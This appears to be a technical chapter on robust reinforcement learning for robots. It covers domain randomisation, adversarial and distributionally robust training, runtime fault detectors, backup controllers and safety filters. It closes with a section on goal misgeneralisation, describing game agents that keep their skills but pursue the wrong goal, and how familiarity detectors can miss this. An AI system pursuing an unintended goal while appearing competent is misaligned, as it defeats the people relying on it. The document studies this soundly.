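An engineer who randomises a simulator has to decide what to vary and how widely. *Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025) lists ranges for a four-legged robot: a payload of 0 to 5 kg, friction within 30% of nominal, motor strength within 10% and a delay of up to 15 milliseconds. FlashSAC's humanoid likewise trained on simulated steps of many heights before it climbed real stairs.

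Randomised parameters have to form physically possible combinations. Static friction is never lower than dynamic friction, but a common simulator routine draws the two independently, then lowers the dynamic value to the static one whenever it is higher. If both come from the same uniform range, the two values end up equal on half of all simulated floors. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) avoids this by drawing the dynamic value first and the static value from the range above it. Randomising the motor gains did not clearly improve that robot's real-world success.

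A policy that has to cope with very different machines may behave cautiously on all of them, so *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* advises measuring the machine's important properties first and randomising only what remains uncertain. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), the error in a humanoid's forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow randomisation ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. Automatic domain randomisation, which *Physical AI* (2026) describes, starts with narrow ranges and widens each one once the policy performs well enough within it.

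### PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 under five levels of randomisation

PPO is the usual partner of domain randomisation, which might suggest that other methods cope badly with a simulator that keeps changing. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, tested this with PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 DeepMind Control Suite tasks. They trained each method without randomisation and at four levels of it, multiplying each of five physical properties by a random factor. The table gives the ranges as changes from the nominal value:

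| Property | Narrow | Moderate | Broad | Extensive | Shifted test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass | ±15% | ±20% | ±30% | −50% to +80% | 15–30% up or down |
| Damping | −30% to +50% | −40% to +70% | −50% to +100% | −70% to +200% | 30–50% down or 50–100% up |
| Motor strength | ±15% | ±20% | ±30% | −50% to +60% | 15–30% up or down |
| Friction | ±30% | ±40% | ±50% | −70% to +100% | 30–50% up or down |
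| Link length | ±5% | ±10% | ±15% | ±20% | 5–15% up or down |

They then ran the frozen policies in two tests. The nominal-centred test used the narrow ranges, and the shifted test used the ranges in the last column, which leave out the region around the nominal values. Within each test, every method ran on the same 15 simulated machines, with ten episodes on each.

Randomisation helped all three methods on some tasks, but no method consistently benefited most. It substantially improved SAC on two walking-robot tasks, Walker Walk and Walker Stand. Widening the randomisation ranges did not steadily improve transfer. In the nominal-centred test, narrow randomisation often beat none, but wider ranges could reduce the gain. In the shifted test, the broad and extensive ranges covered every test machine but did not consistently beat the narrower ones. On Finger Spin, policies trained with narrow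 randomisation did well under all three methods, although every shifted machine lay outside their training range.

Hamed and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between coverage and concentration of experience. This trade-off can be steep. If the simulator draws the five properties independently, only about one in 600 machines from the extensive training level falls inside the narrow range on all five. The moderate level also covers little of the shifted test, because only about one in 84 shifted machines lies within its range on every property.

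The transfer results come from the best training run for each method and level. With six seeds, as in the study's learning curves, a method that fails in half of its runs would still succeed at least once 98% of the time. Wide randomisation could therefore make one method much less reliable than another, and the comparison would not necessarily show it. The spread in the published plots also reflects differences between test machines, not between training runs.

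In the same study, SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer environment steps than PPO, but PPO often reached a good policy in less wall-clock time. PPO collected data from 2,048 simulators at once, while SAC and TD-MPC2 each used one, so this compares common set-ups more than algorithms. FastSAC and FlashSAC show that off-policy methods can also use parallel simulation. The supplement labels the randomised PPO runs "PPO32" without explanation, so it is unclear whether those runs also used 2,048 simulators.

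All the tests used the training simulator with different parameters. A real machine can also differ in ways that no parameter describes, such as a loose gear or a bending link. The results are good evidence against choosing PPO merely because the simulator is randomised, but they don't show which parameter ranges would work on hardware.

### Adversaries that disturb the machine

Random draws rarely find the combination of forces that would topple a robot. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second policy to find it. The adversary applies limited forces to the robot's body, and the two policies train in turn, as in ATLA. The aim is

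max over π of min over ν of E[ sum of rewards when π controls the motors and ν the disturbing forces ].

A policy trained to withstand well-chosen pushes may also cope with a heavier body or less friction, even if it never trained with those changes. However, RARL was not consistently better than PPO or SAC in the cart-pole tests by Glossop and colleagues.

Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (2021), tested an adversarial version of SAC. The adversary shifts the next state in the critic's target by a small amount, so the critic learns lower values for actions that leave the robot in a precarious position. After training, they changed the robot's mass or friction, both of which had stayed fixed in the simulator. With ten seeds per method, the adversarial policies kept higher returns over a wider range of both changes on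 Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. The method did not help on HalfCheetah or Humanoid, because no single limit on the adversary suited every task.

The best adversary was a simple linear function of the state and action. It did better than one that followed the critic's gradient, probably because the gradient often points to where the critic is wrong rather than to where the robot is likely to fail.

### Robustness to disturbed actions

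Some dynamics mismatches are equivalent to an error in the motor command. For example, if a system's dynamics are a factor times the state x, plus the motor's push, then changing the factor from 1.1 to 1.7 has the same effect as adding 0.6x to the push. While x stays within 0.5 of zero, that error is at most 0.3, so a policy that tolerates any action error up to 0.3 also tolerates the change in factor. A slippery floor isn't equivalent to a command error, because it changes forces that the motors don't control directly.

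Chen Tessler and colleagues proposed two versions of action-robust training in 2019. In one, an adversary's action replaces the policy's action with a fixed probability. In the other, the machine carries out a weighted mixture of the two. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, removed the separate adversary. They train an extra critic on the worst-case target

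y = r + γ · min Q_adv(s', a' + d), with the minimum over all errors d within the bound,

and update the actor with a weighted sum of the gradients from this critic and the ordinary one. If the two gradients conflict, the program removes the conflicting part of each. Applied to TD3, the method is called OA-TD3.

Each cell gives the return with clean actions, then the return under the strongest attack tested. The column for the 2019 method shows the better of its two versions.

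| Task | TD3 | TD3 with random action noise | 2019 method | OA-TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The 2019 method lost most of its clean return on Ant and HalfCheetah, which is a large loss when an adversary may never appear. OA-TD3 had the highest return in every column, including without an attack. Under the strongest attack, however, its lead over plain random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah was smaller than the reported errors. The PPO version had a clearer gain on Hopper, with a return of 2,575 under attack compared with 1,473 for ordinary PPO. Nie and colleagues tuned the error bound and the weighting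 for each task. These comparisons cover disturbed actions, so they don't show how the policies would handle a different mass or friction.

### Distributionally robust SAC

A robust Markov decision process describes the worst case more generally. It has a set of possible next-state distributions for every state and action, instead of a single one, and a policy's value is its return under the worst choice from those sets. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses sets that include every distribution whose KL divergence from the nominal one is at most δ.

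Suppose an action normally leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a fall worth 0 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is 9. With δ = 0.044, the worst distribution in the set raises the probability of a fall to 0.2, and the expected value drops to 8.

Searching over all distributions would be impossible for a robot, but the problem has an equivalent form with one unknown number β. The target becomes

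y = r + γ · max over β ≥ 0 of ( −β · log E[exp(−V(s')/β)] − β·δ ),

where E is the average under the nominal dynamics. V(s') includes SAC's entropy bonus. In the example, the maximum is at β = 12.3 and again gives 8. DR-SAC trains a network to output β for each state and action, which avoids solving a separate problem for every transition.

DR-SAC learns offline, from a fixed log and without a simulator, so it also has to estimate the nominal dynamics. It does this by training a variational autoencoder, a generative model, on the log to produce possible next states. The KL divergence is infinite if a distribution includes a next state that has zero probability under the nominal dynamics. A deterministic simulator allows only one next state, so the exact set contains only the nominal dynamics, whatever its radius, and excludes those of a heavier robot. DR-SAC's convergence proof therefore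 doesn't guarantee robustness to a changed mass or length, and it also assumes a finite number of actions. DR-SAC can still lower its targets in this case because the autoencoder's samples vary.

DR-SAC's gains over SAC vary widely. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft, Cui and colleagues report that DR-SAC earned 9.8 times SAC's return when engine power fell by 30%. A ratio like that can be large because SAC's return is close to zero. When power fell by 20%, DR-SAC scored 240 and every other method scored less than 180. When a pendulum's length changed by 20%, DR-SAC did 35% better than SAC. On HalfCheetah, with the damping of the back joints changed by up to 50%, DR-SAC stayed above 6,300 while SAC fell below 5,950, a difference of about 6%. DR-SAC took up to 2.6 times as long to train as SAC.

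### The cost of a larger set

A larger uncertainty set makes the policy robust to more machines but lowers its return on the nominal one. If the plant's factor can lie anywhere from 1.1 to 1.7, the worst-case gain of 1.4 lowers the nominal machine's return by 0.025. Extending the set to 2.3 raises the gain to 1.7 and the reduction in return to 0.141. If the largest and smallest factors differ by 2 or more, no fixed gain keeps every machine stable.

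KL sets quickly become pessimistic as δ grows. With δ = 1, the worst distribution in the earlier example raises the chance of a fall from 10% to 69%, and this increase can apply at every step. An untrained agent that must plan for such dynamics may expect every action to fail.

Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small δ and let the agent's progress determine how fast it grows. They use the number β from the target above, because it measures how much value a slightly larger set would cost. In the example, raising δ by 0.01 lowers the value by about 0.12. After each round of training, the program updates

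δ ← δ − η · [ γ/(1 − γ) · (average β) + 2α · (δ − δ_target) ],

where η is a step size and α sets how strongly δ moves towards its target. The set grows quickly when extra robustness is cheap and slowly, or not at all, when it is expensive. It may also stop short of the target. With γ = 0.99, α = 1 and an average β that stays at 0.01, δ settles at about 0.5 for a target of 1.

The experiments tested the schedule with PPO, SAC and DDPG on four robots, using five seeds and a million steps per run. Each table cell gives two returns, the first from tests that varied the physical parameters by up to 10% and the second from tests that varied them by up to 30%. The fixed budget was δ = 1 throughout training.

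| Method and task | Ordinary | Fixed budget | Self-paced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, Hopper | 1,083 / 562 | 529 / 394 | 1,280 / 654 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 1,625 / 915 | 477 / 393 | 2,015 / 1,078 |
| SAC, Walker2d | 4,130 / 2,219 | 4,001 / 1,997 | 5,212 / 3,318 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 675 / 512 | 815 / 601 | 993 / 832 |

With PPO on these two robots, training with the fixed budget did much worse than training without robustness, and the self-paced schedule avoided that drop. Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1% over the alternatives. But the ordinary and self-paced PPO policies both lost about half of their return between the 10% and 30% tests, so the schedule improved the PPO policies without making them much less sensitive to change. With SAC on Walker2d, the self-paced policy lost a smaller share of its return, 36% compared with 46%.

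The "domain randomisation" baseline draws δ at random and leaves the physics unchanged. With DDPG on Hopper, it beat the self-paced schedule, scoring 1,217 in the 10% test. The experiments don't compare robust training with ordinary randomisation of mass and friction, which is the comparison an engineer would most need.

### Inferring the dynamics from recent history

A policy with memory can use a different gain on each machine. On the plant, the factor can be calculated from one step as (x' − u)/x. If a push of −0.6 from x = 0.5 leads to −0.05, the factor is 1.1, and if it leads to 0.25, the factor is 1.7. In either case, the next push can bring the plant exactly to zero. An imperfect sensor makes this less reliable. An error of 0.05 in the new position changes the estimated factor by 0.1 when the step starts at x = 0.5, but by 1 when it starts at x = 0.05. One step may therefore give a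 poor estimate when the plant is already near zero, so the policy has to combine many steps.

Training for a robot usually has two stages. First, the policy learns in a randomised simulator and receives the true physical properties, or a compressed code for them, as extra inputs. Then a second network, the adaptation module, learns to predict those inputs from recent observations and actions. On the real robot, where the true values are unknown, the policy uses the module's estimates instead. Rapid motor adaptation, a 2021 method for a real four-legged robot, works this way.

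*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) acknowledges that such methods have transferred to real robots, but argues that they only select the most suitable dynamics from the training distribution. The policy's parameters never change. On the plant, this selection helps by removing the compromise between factors 1.1 and 1.7. It helps less outside the trained range. A module that never estimates more than 1.7 would still control a machine with factor 2.0 but lose control of one with factor 2.8.

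### Using data from the real machine

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) reports tests of a real legged robot in conditions outside its policy's training range. The policy, which had trained with ordinary randomisation, failed every trial with a 15 kg payload and every trial on an oil-coated plastic sheet. Under the payload, the robot's body sagged and its steps became irregular.

To fix these failures, the researchers went beyond estimating the dynamics from history. For each condition, they collected about 30 minutes of real data with 20 different policies, used it to adjust a learned model of the robot's dynamics, and trained the policy further inside that model. The new policy succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on the oil. Five trials per condition are enough to show a large improvement over a policy that failed every time, but too few to show that the new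 policy rarely fails.

This method needs half an hour of data under the condition in which the original policy falls, so it suits a known change, such as a new payload, better than a sudden one. History-based adaptation can respond within a few steps, but only to changes within the range its training prepared it for. Training can also include real data from the start. *Physical AI* reports a 2025 study by Maddukuri and colleagues in which adding simulated data to real demonstrations improved performance on a real arm and a humanoid by 38% on average. Simulated data still helped with 400 real demonstrations, but the gains from it levelled off unless the amount of real data also grew.

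## Catching failures in operation

A policy outputs an action at every step, even in conditions outside its training range, so engineers need a separate way to detect the shift.

### Why confidence and value prove nothing

The spread of the actor's action distribution rarely works as a measure of uncertainty. PPO's spread is often the same for all observations, so it doesn't change when an observation is unusual. SAC's spread does depend on the observation, but training doesn't control its value on inputs the network never received. The tanh squashing function can even make the policy look more certain as inputs become more extreme. For example, if a large position pushes the raw mean to −3, tanh shrinks the spread of the action to about 1% of the raw spread.

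A critic's value is also an unreliable sign of failure, since it can be far too high for actions missing from the data. Even an accurate critic evaluates only the observation, which may not match the machine's true state. Suppose the position sensor on the plant x' = 1.1x + u sticks at 0, the most common reading in training. The critic gives this reading the best possible value and the halving policy outputs no push, while the true position drifts away from zero.

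Engineers add a detector that computes a score at each step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Studies mostly report the detector's AUROC, the probability that a random faulty case gets a higher score than a random normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

### Disagreement among critics

Several critics trained from different initial weights learn similar values where data are plentiful and extrapolate differently elsewhere, so the variance of their outputs can serve as a score for how unfamiliar an input is. The two critics in TD3 or SAC give only a weak version of this score because they share many of their errors.

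Disagreement among the critics can reveal a rarely visited state, but not a change in dynamics while the machine stays in often visited states. If the plant's factor rises from 1.1 to 1.3, all the critics still output the old value at position 0.5, so their disagreement doesn't increase.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, measured this gap with UBOOD, a related detector that switches off random units in a network and records how much its output varies. On the simulated Ant robot, UBOOD had an AUROC of 0.877 for rarely visited states but 0.376 for changed physical parameters, which is worse than guessing. The altered robot therefore tended to get lower anomaly scores than the normal one. On three simpler tasks, UBOOD's AUROC was 0.755 to 0.850 for rare states and 0.583 to 0.669 for changed parameters.

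### Density of observations and learned features

A density detector records what the policy's last hidden layer outputs on training data, fits a distribution to these features and treats improbable features as a warning. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

z = (f − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − m),

where f is the current feature vector, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance in training. The covariance lets the score react to odd combinations. Suppose two sensors measure the same joint with equal spread, and their difference normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Readings of 0.5 and −0.5 may each be ordinary, but their difference is ten standard deviations from normal, so the score is 100.

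Learned features make density estimation practical for camera images, but they discard information the network didn't use. The halving policy pushes at full strength at every position beyond 1.67. If a feature saturates there too, positions 2 and 9 look the same, even though 2 is easy to recover from and 9 is close to the point where recovery becomes impossible.

Density detectors also miss faults that produce ordinary observations at the wrong time, such as a delay that makes a camera image arrive ten steps late.

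### Error in predicting the next observation

A third kind of detector learns a model of the machine, predicts the next observation from the current one and the action, and uses the prediction error as its score. On the plant, the model predicts 1.1x + u. If the factor becomes 1.3, the error is 0.2x, which is 0.2 at x = 1 but only 0.02 at x = 0.1. With sensor noise of 0.05, the fault is hard to detect near zero, which is where a good policy keeps the plant. The detector also misses the stuck sensor at first, because the model predicts 0 from a reading of 0 and no push, and the sensor still reads 0. A small test push of 0.2 would reveal the fault, because the model would predict 0.2 and the reading would stay at 0.

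In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, where a DQN controlled the spacecraft with four discrete actions. They fitted each detector to 30 normal flights and tested it on 20 faulty flights per fault. Each flight lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began at step 166. The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each of seven faults. "False alarms" is the share of normal steps flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps. The delay is measured with a different threshold, set for each detector from normal flights, and a flight without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

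| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Mean delay (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor noise | Rolling statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density of observations | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Stuck engine command | Density of observations | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Every movement 2.2 times as large | Prediction error | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements that grow gradually | Prediction error | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
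| Delayed observations | Prediction error | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | Prediction error | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The density detector here scored raw observations, so the results don't measure how well it would work with learned features. It caught the stuck engine because the fault soon drove the spacecraft into unusual states. Prediction error had the best average AUROC, 0.874, and scored highest on every fault that changed how the spacecraft moved. However, it needed a large change to work well. Its AUROC was 0.61 when movements were 15% larger than normal and 0.83 when they were 60% larger.

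Prediction error ranked faulty steps well but almost never raised an alarm in time, because its threshold was the highest error in a set of normal data. Rolling statistics, which summarise the last few observations, ranked the enlarged movements slightly less well (0.899) but raised the alarm after 27 steps on average, compared with 297 for prediction error.

Five of the nine faults, including the sensor noise, the shifted readings and the delay, were applied to the recording after the flight, so the policy never reacted to them. On a real machine the policy would act on the bad readings, which might make the fault easier to detect or crash the machine before the fault is detected. The benchmark also covers only one policy on one task.

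A detector can also look good because its score changes during every flight, faulty or not. Mittag and colleagues tested a detector that measured how quickly nearby trajectories diverge. Its AUROC was 0.901 when they compared steps before and after the fault, but 0.539 when they compared faulty flights with normal flights at the same time steps.

Rolling statistics can be simple. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) used only two per sensor in *DEEDEE*: the mean over a window and the similarity of the latest reading to the earlier ones. They report accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than strong alternatives, with roughly 600 times less computation than a detector that uses 794 statistics.

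### A guarantee calibrated on normal data

Prashant and colleagues' own detector uses five generative networks trained to reconstruct the next state from the current one. On Ant, it scored 0.936 for rare states, 0.860 for changed parameters and 0.768 for randomly disturbed actions. It therefore detects both kinds of shift better than UBOOD. PEDM, an earlier prediction-error detector, scored nearly as high for changed parameters, at 0.853.

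They also claim to guarantee a detection rate of 1 − δ, but the calibration uses only data from the training environment. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is an error that 95% of normal transitions exceed. At least 95% of faulty transitions will exceed it too, but only if faults are at least as hard to reconstruct as normal transitions, and normal data can't establish that. The threshold is also impractical because each network flags 95% of normal transitions. The detector raises an alarm only when all five networks flag a transition, but even if their errors were independent, it would flag 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of normal steps. The agreement rule would also lower the detection rate for faults.

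Calibration on normal data can support a different promise, a limit on false alarms. Even that requires the normal data to represent normal operation.

### An alarm budget

For a controller that makes 50 decisions a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per decision gives three false alarms a minute, or 180 an hour. The 17% rate in the table would give 8.5 a second.

One remedy is to respond only after several alarms in a row. This helps less than it would if false alarms were independent, because successive observations are nearly the same, so a false alarm at one step makes another likely at the next. With independent false alarms, three in a row would have a probability of 0.001³ at any step, and the machine would run for 231 days between false responses. This table gives false responses per hour, with 0.1% of normal steps raising an alarm in every column.

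| Alarms required in a row | Independent | 50% chance that an alarm continues | 90% chance that an alarm continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 180 | 90 | 18 |
| 3 | one in 231 days | 23 | 15 |
| 10 | practically none | 0.2 | 7 |

When false alarms are strongly correlated from step to step, requiring three in a row removes less than a fifth of the false responses, because the alarms come in fewer but longer runs and most runs last more than three steps.

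The rule also delays true alarms. If a detector flags 60% of faulty steps independently, the first flag comes after 1.7 steps on average, but the third in a row comes only after nine. A cumulative sum is less affected by a single low score. At each step, it adds the score minus both its normal mean and a small allowance, stays at zero if it would go negative, and triggers an alarm at a fixed limit. With a normal mean of 1, an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, a fault that raises the mean to 2.5 is detected in about five steps, and one that raises it to 1.6 in about 50. The method's performance depends on the score it adds up, and in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark it averaged 0.495, no better than guessing.

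Engineers should therefore measure false responses per hour on complete normal runs instead of multiplying probabilities, because complete runs preserve the correlation. If separate false responses occur independently, three hours without one gives 95% confidence that the rate is below one per hour.

### Handing over to a backup controller

An alarm is useful only if a safe response exists. That response has to work without knowing which component changed, because identifying the component from interaction data alone is an open problem, according to Wibowo and colleagues.

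A verified backup controller is proven to keep a model of the machine safe when it starts from any state in a known recoverable set. For the plant, the rule u = −1.1x, clipped to ±1, recovers from any position within 10 of zero. The guarantee holds only if the dynamics are right, the motor has its stated strength, the position reading is correct, and the backup takes over while the plant is still in the set.

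That last condition limits how long the backup can wait before taking over. If a failing policy pushes at +1 from x = 0, the plant reaches 9.49 after seven steps and 11.4 after eight. The backup must therefore take over within seven steps, or 0.14 seconds at 50 decisions a second. Waiting for three alarms in a row took nine steps on average, so that rule would often act too late.

If the model is wrong, the recoverable set can be smaller than calculated, with no warning. If the factor is really 1.3, no push can bring the plant back from beyond 3.3, and the same failing policy leaves the backup only two steps to take over. The backup should also have its own sensor, since a biased reading from a shared one would affect both controllers.

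### Filtering each action

A safety filter doesn't wait for an alarm. It checks every action and changes it only if necessary. A control barrier function h defines the safe region as the states where h is at least 0, and the filter allows only actions that keep h from falling too quickly. To keep the plant within 8 of zero, take h(x) = 8 − |x| and require

h(x') ≥ 0.5 · h(x).

At x = 7, h is 1, so the next position may be at most 7.5. Without a push it would be 1.1 × 7 = 7.7, so the push must be −0.2 or lower. If the policy outputs +0.3, the filter substitutes −0.2, and if it outputs −0.6, the filter leaves the action unchanged. With the filter, even a policy that always outputs +1 approaches 8 without crossing it.

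This guarantee holds if the plant starts in the safe region, the model and the position reading are correct, the filter runs at every step, and an allowed action always exists within the motor's limits. At x = 8 the required push is −0.8, which the motor can deliver. The filter could not have enforced a limit of 12, because holding the plant there takes a push of −1.2, which is more than the motor can deliver.

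If the filter assumes the wrong dynamics, the plant can become unrecoverable before the filter acts. For positive x, this filter blocks a push of +1 only once x exceeds 5, but if the factor is really 1.3, the plant can't recover once x passes 3.3. An engineer who knows that the factor may reach 1.3 can design the filter for that value, but the safe region must then shrink to about 3, which rules out positions between 3 and 8. A sensor error does less harm in this example. If the position reads 0.5 too low, a policy that always pushes outwards can bring the plant to 8.6, which is outside the safe region but still recoverable.

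An alarm from the prediction-error detector means that the learned model no longer matches the machine. The backup's proof and the filter may rely on similar assumptions, in which case the engineer needs to use a response designed for a range of dynamics or stop the machine.

### Stopping

Stopping is the simplest response, but it works only if the machine is safe once stopped. That is a reasonable assumption for an arm with brakes and clear space around it. An arm moving at 1 metre per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared travels another 10 cm, and waiting ten decisions (0.2 seconds) for more evidence adds 20 cm. Worn brakes or a heavier load lengthen the braking distance, so this response also depends on the arm's dynamics.

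A quadrotor falls if its motors stop, and the plant drifts away from zero when nothing pushes it. Such machines need a backup, such as a controlled landing, and a detector with frequent false alarms would trigger it many times a day.

### Keeping the skill and pursuing the wrong goal

A policy can fail even when the machine, its sensors and the filter all work correctly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills but its behaviour fits a different reward from the one it was trained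 on.

The same thing happened in other games. Agents trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner after the cheese had moved. Agents rewarded only for opening chests, and trained with twice as many chests as keys, went out of their way to collect surplus keys when keys were plentiful.

In place of the coin, the critic learned to value the wall at the end of the level, while the actor learned to move right. The critic's value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest value just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases where it got there. A likely reason is that moving right never took the agent past the wall in training, because the wall was solid and reaching the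 coin ended the episode.

An operator watching the critic would have seen its value estimate drop after the agent passed through the wall. In an ordinary level with the coin moved, the agent would have reached the end with a high value estimate but received no reward.

### Why familiar inputs don't rule this out

An agent can pursue the wrong goal even in situations that were part of its training, so a familiarity detector may miss the failure, though it might flag a coin in an unusual place. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained PPO in small mazes and varied the share of levels in which the cheese was away from its usual corner. With domain randomisation, agents still went for the corner unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere.

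If the cheese is away from its usual place in 1% of training levels, an agent that ignores it loses at most 1% of the best possible return, which is easy to miss in a noisy training curve. A detector that flags only 0.1% of the training data must classify most of those levels as familiar. Prediction error doesn't help detect them either, because the walls and movements follow the same rules as in the other levels.

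### Later tests and remedies

More varied training often helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level could find coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) again found that a standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, ran past a coin that had been moved.

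The engineer still has to guess which correlation to break. Regret-based training tries to find it automatically. A level's regret is the best achievable return minus the agent's return, so it is high when the agent ignores the cheese. The program selects high-regret levels more often. In the cheese task, regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese away from its usual place. The strongest version, which also edited levels and knew the best achievable return exactly, worked at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%.

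That exact return is rarely available. In the keys-and-chests task, when Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated it from the best return seen so far, the level-editing method did worse than domain randomisation. High returns were rare, so the program underestimated the regret of the levels that mattered. All the regret-based methods also need a simulator that can produce the situations that reveal the failure, and a correct reward in those situations.

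Retraining a policy doesn't necessarily remove its earlier goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 PPO agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. When they offered each agent pairs of objects, including unfamiliar ones, a single score per object predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents had mostly followed colour when the two conflicted. A result from one network and task is therefore weak evidence about another.

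Some shifts make agents lose their skills more often than they make them pursue a wrong goal. Wang and Liu (2025) found this in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* when they placed extra objects in the kitchen of Overcooked, a cooking game.

All these agents chose from discrete moves in games or mazes, so the percentages don't transfer to a robot that outputs torques, though the same cause could make it fail. If an arm trains with the correct part always on the left, a policy that reaches left earns the same return as one that recognises the part. In operation, a barcode scanner at the delivery point will show when the arm has delivered the wrong part, even if its movements are smooth and its camera images look familiar.
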